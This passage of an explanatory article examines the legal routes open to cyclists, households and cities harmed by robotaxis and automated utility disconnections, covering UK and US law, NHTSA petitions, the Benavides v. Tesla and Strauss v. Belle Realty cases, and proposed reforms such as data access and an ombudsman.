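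Robotaxis produce far more incidents, most of them minor. An inspector who studied one of Waymo's stops during the San Francisco blackout might have found that the car was waiting for remote assistance, but would have needed data on the whole fleet to see why responses took so long. The Act lets inspectors publish wider safety information as well as investigate single events, so they could look for such patterns. That work would require different skills from examining wreckage, and probably far more than one inspector.

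The evidence is also harder to use. A robotaxi company stores its recordings in its own systems and may be the only one with the tools to replay what the software did. Inspectors can compel it to hand over data, but they need to know what to ask for. According to the law firm Shoosmiths, the government has asked what skills and resources the inspectors will need, and how to balance openness with companies' commercial interests.

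Because software changes faster than aircraft, a company could update the software involved in a crash several times before the inspector's report appeared. Waymo, for example, had already updated every car before it filed its school-bus recall. An inspector could order the company to preserve a copy of the old version while letting it fix the cars on the road. Even if the company has fixed the fault, the report could show why its testing missed it, which may help prevent another.

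### What is in force in late 2026

| Provision | Status |
|---|---|
| Insurer's duty to pay | In force since April 2021, but only for vehicles on an official list |
| Permits for automated passenger services | In force since May 15, 2026 |
| Fines for breaching permit conditions | Not in force by June 12, 2026 |
| Vehicle authorization, information duties and safety-information offenses | Not in force by June 12, 2026 |
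| Inspectors | Not in force by June 12, 2026 |

The government aims to implement the 2024 Act fully by 2027, according to Slaughter and May's *Shaping the Future of Automated Vehicles*. The government can't authorize any vehicle until both Houses of Parliament have approved a statement of safety principles. The statement was still a draft in September 2026, when the transport technology association ITS UK supported it in its *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026).

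The Act's safety principles must aim to make automated cars at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". Waymo's published comparison with ordinary drivers would not be enough to show that its cars meet this standard.

The government also has to write the detailed regulations. Its call for evidence, which ran from December 2025 to March 2026, covered licensing, insurance, data, penalties and incident investigation. The government asked open questions and made no firm proposals, so the 2027 date leaves little room for delay.

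Until authorization begins, the 2018 Act covers only vehicles that the transport secretary has listed as able to drive themselves safely. The Vehicle Certification Agency's *Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) and Listing of Self-Driving Vehicles* explains that officials decide case by case whether to list cars with automated lane keeping, a system that drives on motorways. If a pilot robotaxi isn't listed, a cyclist it injures can't use the insurer-first rule and would have to bring an ordinary claim based on fault or a defect. The 2024 Act will eventually replace the list with the register of authorized vehicles.

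### Who can contest a permit

Companies can already apply for permits to carry passengers, because the scheme covers trials as well as finished vehicles. Transport minister Simon Lightwood presented the regulations to Parliament in April (Lightwood, 2026, *Automated passenger services permitting scheme*). A permit can last up to five years, according to the policy tracker Digital Policy Alert.

To permit a taxi-like service, the government needs the consent of every local licensing authority in whose area the service would operate, which in London is TfL. An authority has six weeks to answer, and the law treats it as having consented if it misses the deadline or refuses without written reasons. The government must also consult the emergency services and traffic authorities that it thinks the permit would substantially affect. Austin's school district had no comparable power when it asked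 Waymo to stop driving during school hours.

The London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) describes this consent as TfL's only chance to influence whether a permit is granted. TfL has no say over testing, and in October it had not published guidance on how it would decide. The committee wants the government to transfer the licensing power to TfL. It also reported that no fully driverless passenger service had yet launched in Europe, although companies hoped to start in London before the end of the year.

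Neither Act gives a cyclist or resident a right to have a permit decision reconsidered. Ministers can create reviews or appeals by regulation, but the 2024 Act does not require them to open these to bystanders. A resident can complain to TfL, which could consider the complaint when deciding whether to consent to a future permit. A resident with enough at stake could also ask a court to review whether the government acted lawfully, but the court would not normally decide whether the service was safe enough.

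## What a bystander, a customer or a city can do

An injured cyclist in the United States can sue the robotaxi company, a household can complain about a wrongful disconnection, and a city can object when a company applies for a permit. Getting the software changed is much harder for all three. The table compares their main options, using California's rules for the city and New York law for the household's lawsuit.

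| Route | Who decides | Evidence | Possible remedy | Review of the decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyclist: complaint to NHTSA | Agency staff | The cyclist's own account | Nothing for the cyclist, though it may support an investigation | None |
| Cyclist: defect petition | NHTSA | Signs of a defect in the vehicle or its software | An investigation, possibly a recall | Courts almost never review a refusal |
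| Cyclist: lawsuit | Judge or jury | Proof of negligence or a defect, often from the company's data | Money | Higher court |
| Passenger: arbitration, if the terms of service require it | Private arbitrator | The same proof, usually with less power to demand documents | Money | Very limited |
| Household: complaint to the state utility commission | Commission | Bills and outage records | Reconnection or a bill credit, but usually no damages for injury | Usually a court |
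| Household: lawsuit | Judge or jury | A contract with the utility and proof of gross negligence | Money | Higher court |
| City: protest against a permit | California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) | Dispatch and transit records | Refusal of the permit, or conditions on it | Rehearing, then a court |

### Complaints and defect petitions

Anyone can send NHTSA a complaint, but the agency doesn't have to reply. Under the Safety Act, any interested person can also file a defect petition asking NHTSA to start a proceeding on whether a vehicle has a safety defect, and the agency must decide within 120 days. It carries out a technical review, and its regulation requires it to grant the petition if it finds a "reasonable possibility" that the proceeding would end in the order the petitioner wants. If it refuses, the Act requires it to publish its reasons.

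One person can petition NHTSA alone. In July 1994, Kurt Chadwell wrote to the agency asking it to reopen a closed investigation into power steering leaks and engine fires in cars such as the Ford Taurus. NHTSA turned him down, and seven months after his letter it published its reasons in *Denial of Petition* (1995).

A petition is the closest thing to an appeal that federal vehicle law offers the cyclist, because NHTSA must consider it and answer. But the petition must concern a defect in the vehicle, and the cyclist knows about only one crash. To show that the same software makes the same bad turn elsewhere, the cyclist would have to find similar crashes in a public file that gives the month of each crash but not the day, and may omit the narrative. A consumer group or a city could do this more easily.

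### Why courts rarely review a refusal

If NHTSA refuses the petition, the cyclist will probably have no further appeal. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled in *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985) that judges should presume they cannot review an agency's decision not to enforce the law. In that case, prisoners facing lethal injection had sued the FDA after it refused their request to act against the use of drugs it had never approved for executions.

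The Court reasoned that an agency has to weigh whether anyone broke the law, whether it would win, and whether its staff could do more good on another case, and that it understands these matters better than a court does. The Court also compared a refusal to act to a prosecutor's decision not to charge someone, and said that an agency that doesn't act generally isn't using its power against anyone's liberty or property. By this reasoning, a carmaker loses something a court can protect when NHTSA orders a recall, but an injured cyclist loses nothing of that kind when the agency declines to investigate.

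Congress can override the presumption by giving an agency firm instructions. The Court pointed to a law on union elections that required the labor secretary to investigate a member's complaint and to sue if there was probable cause. A court could check whether the secretary had followed it. The justices also left open whether courts could review a refusal if an agency wrongly believed it had no jurisdiction, or adopted a policy so extreme that it amounted to abandoning its duties. Justice Thurgood Marshall agreed with the result but rejected the presumption. He would have let courts review refusals while usually deferring to the agency.

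Three years later, a federal appeals court applied the presumption to NHTSA. The Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, had petitioned the agency to reopen an investigation of Fords built between 1966 and 1979, and NHTSA had refused. A divided panel of the D.C. Circuit first ruled that courts could examine the refusal and the evidence behind it. After a rehearing with one new judge, the court ruled in *Center for Auto Safety v. Elizabeth H. Dole, Secretary, Department of Transportation* (1988) that they could not. The judges accepted that NHTSA could also consider its resources, priorities and chances of winning, and the regulation gave them no way to judge how much weight each should get, even though its "reasonable possibility" test looked like a standard a court could apply.

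Chief Judge Patricia Wald dissented. NHTSA's published explanation cited only a lack of new engineering evidence, not resources or priorities, and Wald thought the court should accept that this was the agency's reason. Her argument is stronger on the facts of that case. Under the majority's rule, NHTSA can refuse a petition on purely technical grounds and still avoid review because it could have relied on other grounds.

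GAO, the audit office of Congress, has also concluded that NHTSA's refusals fall under the Supreme Court's presumption against judicial review. But the appeals court accepted that an agency can limit its own discretion by regulation and that courts can then enforce those limits. NHTSA could therefore make its refusals reviewable by adopting a stricter test, without waiting for Congress, though it has little reason to do so.

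### Suing the company: Benavides v. Tesla

People can sue whether or not a regulator acts, and bystanders have won a large case. On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit an SUV parked on the shoulder. Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside it. She died, and he was severely injured.

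Autopilot is Level 2 driver assistance, so McGee was supposed to be watching the road. Tesla blamed him for the crash and argued that he had overridden the car's speed control by pressing the accelerator. Angulo and the Benavides family argued that Autopilot was defective and that Tesla had encouraged drivers to trust it too much.

In August 2025, a jury found Tesla 33% responsible for a fatal Autopilot crash. It ordered the company to pay $23.1 million to Angulo and $19.5 million to Benavides' estate in compensation, plus $200 million in punitive damages, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). The compensation is Tesla's one-third share of about $129 million in losses.

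The two sides also fought over the crash data. The Washington Post reported in August 2025 that the car had sent a record of the crash to Tesla's servers within minutes. For years, Tesla told the plaintiffs that it could not find this record. Their lawyers hired a hacker, who recovered a copy from the car's own computer, and Tesla later found the record on its servers. The company denied hiding it and called the failure to find it a mistake. The plaintiffs used the data to argue that Autopilot had detected the obstacles ahead but had not warned McGee. A court order to hand over evidence achieves little if the company fails to find the evidence and the other side can't prove that it exists.

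Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which lists the appeal as pending, filed a brief on July 9 urging the court not to impose a duty on carmakers to adopt safety features that are not standard in the industry. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues more narrowly that Tesla should not owe punitive damages, because the jury put most of the blame on the driver and Tesla's conduct was not reprehensible enough.

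The attorneys general of the three states want the court to throw out the verdict or, failing that, limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. If the court calculated that limit from Tesla's share of the compensation, the punitive award would fall to about $128 million and the total to about $170 million, still far more than the $60 million settlement Tesla had rejected (Electrek, 2026).

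Few bystanders could bring a case like this one. The verdict came more than six years after the crash, and the plaintiffs needed someone who could extract hidden data from a car's computer. Lawyers will put that much time and money into a case over a death and a severe injury, but probably not into one over a broken collarbone. A cyclist whose bicycle was damaged could go to small claims court, which in California hears individuals' claims of up to $12,500. But small claims courts have no formal process for demanding the other side's records, so the cyclist might never see the robotaxi's video.

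A large verdict also gives the company a financial reason to fix the design, but the jury doesn't decide what the fix should be or check that it works.

### Passengers, bystanders and arbitration

A robotaxi passenger may have fewer options than a cyclist the car hits, because passengers usually accept terms of service when they open an account, and those terms may include an arbitration clause. American courts generally enforce these clauses, so an arbitrator hears the passenger's claim instead of a jury. Arbitration is often faster and cheaper than a trial, but the proceedings are usually private and courts can overturn the result only on narrow grounds. Many clauses also bar class actions.

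An arbitration clause in a robotaxi company's terms of service generally doesn't apply to a cyclist, who never agreed to it. Benavides and Angulo weren't parties to Tesla's contract with its customer, and their case led to a public trial, a published verdict and evidence that other injured people can study. If a robotaxi crashed and injured both its passenger and a cyclist, the same camera footage could be shown in open court in the cyclist's case and stay confidential in the passenger's arbitration.

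### Injured in a blackout: Strauss v. Belle Realty

In an electricity case, having no contract with the utility can defeat the claim. On July 13, 1977, the power system run by the utility Con Edison failed and left most of New York City dark for 25 hours. Julius Strauss, 77, lived in a Queens apartment building where an electric pump supplied the water. On the second day, he went to the basement to get water and fell on the dark, defective stairs.

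Strauss had a contract with Con Edison for the electricity in his apartment, but his landlord, Belle Realty, held the contract for the electricity on the stairs. In an earlier case, a jury had found Con Edison grossly negligent. After lightning struck the system, a Con Edison employee had failed to follow instructions to shed load (reduce demand to protect the rest of the grid).

Strauss still lost his claim against the utility. In *Strauss v. Belle Realty Co* (1985), Judge Kaye, writing for New York's highest court, accepted that such an injury might be foreseeable and that a company can sometimes owe a duty to people outside its contracts. But she reasoned that if Con Edison owed a duty to tenants on a dark staircase, it would also owe one to their guests, to delivery workers and to customers in dark shops. The court wanted to keep liability to a "controllable degree", so it limited the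 company's duty to its contracts. The ruling did not prevent Strauss from suing his landlord over the stairs.

Judge Bernard Meyer objected that nobody had shown that such claims would cripple Con Edison. The company could ask its regulator for higher rates or accept lower profits, and Meyer thought it should have to prove that neither would be enough. He also pointed out that the majority's rule perversely makes a grossly negligent company less responsible the more people it injures.

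The rule has lasted. The New York Appellate Digest (2015) describes a similar claim by a man who fell in a common area of his apartment building during a power cut. The court held that Con Edison owed him no duty and added that his claim would have failed anyway because he didn't know what had made him fall.

Strauss would be a weaker precedent in a case where software wrongly disconnected forty houses. The court was worried about millions of possible claimants, and a single street has perhaps a hundred. Thompson (1983), a judge who ruled on Strauss in the lower appeals court, distinguished the blackout from one in which Con Edison had deliberately cut off a single building. The forty houses fall somewhere between the two, because the disconnection is targeted but based on a mistake.

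A resident who pays the bill and falls at home would have a contract with the utility, which Strauss lacked for the stairs. But New York utilities' approved terms limit their liability to gross negligence or willful misconduct, and one misread sensor is unlikely to count as either. Ignoring ten earlier misreadings might, but the evidence would be in switching logs that the company may never have had to show anyone. A visitor who fell might have no claim, and the court left open whether the bill payer's spouse would have one.

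### What cities can control

A state *preempts* local law when it stops cities from making their own rules on a subject. Texas has barred its cities from regulating automated vehicles since 2017, and Austin's school district could only ask Waymo to stop driving during school hours. In California, cities can't regulate matters covered by the state vehicle code unless the code lets them. They can ticket a badly parked robotaxi, but the DMV and the CPUC decide whether the company may operate.

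A California city can file a protest when a company asks the CPUC for permission to start or expand a passenger service. If the request is an advice letter, the simplest type, anyone has 20 days to protest, and the company can reply. The protest must give specific grounds and cannot reopen questions the commission has already settled. A party that loses before the commission can apply for a rehearing and then ask a state court to review the decision. This gives cities something much closer to an appeal than the cyclist or the household has.

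San Francisco has tried all of these steps. In January 2023, its transportation authority asked the CPUC to reject Waymo's request for citywide commercial service. It cited 911 calls about cars that had blocked traffic for a few minutes to several hours, according to the California State Assembly. The authority thought it was hearing about only a fraction of the stops, because many happened late at night and few people would think to call 911 about a stationary car.

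The commission approved the expansion of both Waymo and Cruise that August, and within days Cruise's cars were blocking emergency crews. San Francisco applied for a rehearing and in December sued over Waymo's permit, but Waymo kept operating. The city was entitled to an answer from the commission but could not persuade it to give obstruction more weight.

San Diego started earlier, before Waymo had launched there. In November 2025, a taxi advisory committee recommended formal protests to the CPUC and the DMV, according to OB Rag's *Roadblocks Mount to Waymo Coming to San Diego* (2025). In January 2026, the region's transit board voted 12-1 to oppose any expansion without local oversight and urged the state to let communities vote on driverless cars (Times of San Diego, 2026). The city council followed in September with a unanimous resolution, reported in Voice of San Diego's *City Council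 Wants a Say on Waymo* (2026).

The San Diego City Council's resolution only asks the state for local control of autonomous vehicles, despite headlines about the city regulating Waymo (Giraudet, 2026, *San Diego City Council passes resolution to regulate Waymo and autonomous vehicles*). Local transportation officials repeated the request in November, after the DMV's freeway restriction and an incident at a San Diego trolley station (Murga, 2026, *Push for local control of driverless vehicles continues*). In July, San Francisco's mayor, Daniel Lurie, backed a proposal in Congress to control driverless cars, particularly around first responders (DiFeliciantonio, 2026, *San Francisco is taking its Waymo worries to Washington*).

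Cities can also hold hearings. At San Francisco's hearing on the blackout, Waymo agreed that companies relied too much on first responders to move disabled cars, according to SFCTA. Recovering the cost of that work is harder, because American courts generally don't let a city charge a wrongdoer for emergency services unless a statute allows it.

The case for more local power is that cities have the dispatch records, know which streets fire engines use, and deal with the consequences when a car blocks one. The main argument against it is that companies would face different rules in every city. Waymo operates in 15 American cities (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*), and some metropolitan areas contain dozens of municipalities. A city might also ban robotaxis for reasons unrelated to safety. Councilmember Sean Elo-Rivera, who chairs San Diego's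 taxi committee, said his main concern was the livelihoods of human drivers. That is a legitimate political concern, but a ban based on it could lead to more deaths if Waymo's injury record holds up in San Diego.

Giving cities a narrower power would avoid most of this problem. The state could let them set conditions backed by their own records, such as keeping autonomous vehicles away from a fire station's exit, and let companies appeal to the CPUC if a condition had no reasonable basis.

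### Why the gap exists

One partial explanation for the gap is that appeals begin with a decision addressed to someone. A family that loses a welfare benefit gets a letter it can challenge, while the cyclist gets no such letter after an encounter with a robotaxi. However, NHTSA addresses its refusal of a defect petition to a named person, who still can't get a court to review it. Even without such a decision, California cities can protest against permits that the CPUC issues to someone else.

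The cyclist can't challenge NHTSA's refusal in court because the agency has discretion over enforcement. Congress could change this by writing firmer instructions, as the union-election law shows. But the benefit would be limited, because a court that found NHTSA's reasoning inadequate would normally send the petition back, and the agency could refuse again with better reasons. Enforcement discretion played no part in Strauss's defeat, since he was suing a company.

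Missing data makes every route slower and more expensive. It may have added years to Benavides, but the plaintiffs eventually got the data and won. Strauss, by contrast, lost even though a jury had already established what Con Edison did wrong. Better access to data would help people who already have a legal claim, but it would not create one for those who don't.

Some harms are too small and widely spread for any one person to pursue. During the San Francisco blackout, a robotaxi blocked a transit vehicle for 41 minutes. If the transit vehicle had 40 passengers who valued their time at $20 an hour, each lost about $14 and together they lost about $550. Nobody would sue over either sum. A city can combine these losses into a single complaint, as San Francisco did, but because of preemption it had to take its evidence to a state commission.

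Limits on a utility's legal duty are the clearest barrier for people hurt by a power failure. The fear of unlimited liability is reasonable for a citywide blackout, but courts could treat small outages differently, or lawmakers could cap payments, instead of excluding everyone who lacks a contract with the utility. New York already requires utilities to credit customers' bills after some outages that last more than three days. Under Britain's rule for automated vehicles, insurers similarly pay injured people first, without waiting for a court to find fault.

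No single right of appeal would solve all three problems, because the main obstacle differs in each. The cyclist needs evidence and a regulator that has to act on it, the visitor in the dark house needs a legal duty, and the city needs powers that the state has kept for itself.

### A right to contest AI decisions

The law professors Margot Kaminski and Jennifer Urban make the fullest American case for such a right in *The Right to Contest AI* (2021). They observe that American proposals for regulating AI concentrate on checking whole systems in advance. They want to add an individual right to challenge a decision, modeled on due process, the constitutional requirement that the government give people notice and a fair hearing before it takes away their liberty or property.

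The constitutional principle doesn't bind private companies, but Kaminski and Urban point out that other laws already require companies to hear challenges. For example, when a customer disputes a credit card charge, the card issuer must acknowledge the dispute within 30 days, then investigate and resolve it within two billing cycles, or 90 days at most. Congress imposed these requirements on private companies, and the card industry has continued to operate under them.

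Their article mostly concerns decisions that someone can reverse, such as university admissions and loans. A robotaxi may decide to turn in a fraction of a second and hit a cyclist before anyone has time to object. Contesting the decision afterward can't undo the injury.

This objection is right about the individual turn, but the same software will make a similar turn tomorrow. The company chose how large a gap the car needs before crossing a cycle lane, or trained a model that learned it. Someone can reconsider that gap, the route, the company's conclusion that the cyclist was at fault, and the regulator's decision to take no action. Before the next cold evening, the company responsible for the power cut can review the threshold that triggered it.

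Changing the software is a harder problem because it affects everyone else on the road. If the cyclist persuades the company to make its cars brake earlier, other drivers may rear-end those cars more often. The cyclist is asking for a new rule for thousands of cars, whereas a person who contests a loan refusal is asking for a different result in one case. One injured person shouldn't be able to dictate that rule, but could reasonably demand that the company or regulator examine the crash, consider whether the rule should change, and explain its decision.

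### Remedies that could work

The simplest reform would be to give injured people the data about their own crash. A 2015 federal law makes the data in a car's crash recorder the property of the owner or lessee. For a robotaxi, that is usually the company, so an injured cyclist has no claim to the data without a court order. A new rule could require the company to hand over the video, speed, braking and software version within 30 days of a request. The recording should continue until the car has stopped for good, because a clip that ended at the impact would have left out the worst part of the Cruise collision. The company could blur other people's faces and omit its source code.

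A duty to reply would require companies to respond to what the data showed, which access to the data alone wouldn't do. The added work would be modest. NHTSA expects about 2,810 five-day crash reports a year on vehicles with automated driving systems. If one person from each crash asked for an explanation and each answer took two hours, the replies would take 5,620 hours a year, or the work of about three full-time employees nationwide. Companies might send everyone the same empty letter, so the rule could require each reply to state what the system detected, what it did, and whether the company had changed anything as a result.

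An *ombudsman*, an independent official who handles complaints, would suit people whose losses are too small for a lawsuit. The ombudsman could examine confidential data without publishing it and check whether the company's explanation matched the logs. Britain's Energy Ombudsman can already issue decisions that bind an energy supplier if the customer accepts them. An American version would have to accept complaints from people who are not customers, or it would exclude the cyclist and anyone in Strauss's position. It would also need engineers to interpret the logs, or it would have to rely on the company's interpretation.

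Collective petitions would better suit a fault that affects thousands of people slightly, since none of these remedies would work well for it. Congress could require NHTSA to investigate whenever a city or a group of residents documented a set number of similar incidents, such as five cars from one company blocking emergency vehicles within six months. The agency would have to publish its findings, and a court could check whether it had investigated, much as courts can with complaints about union elections.

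The threshold for a mandatory investigation should depend on documented incidents, not signatures. Otherwise a taxi association, or a robotaxi company that wanted to tie up a rival, could trigger an investigation by asking people on a mailing list to sign. Even then, mandatory investigations would take staff away from other defects, some of them more dangerous. Congress could reduce the extra work by letting NHTSA combine similar petitions and close a case early if the company proved it had already fixed the fault.
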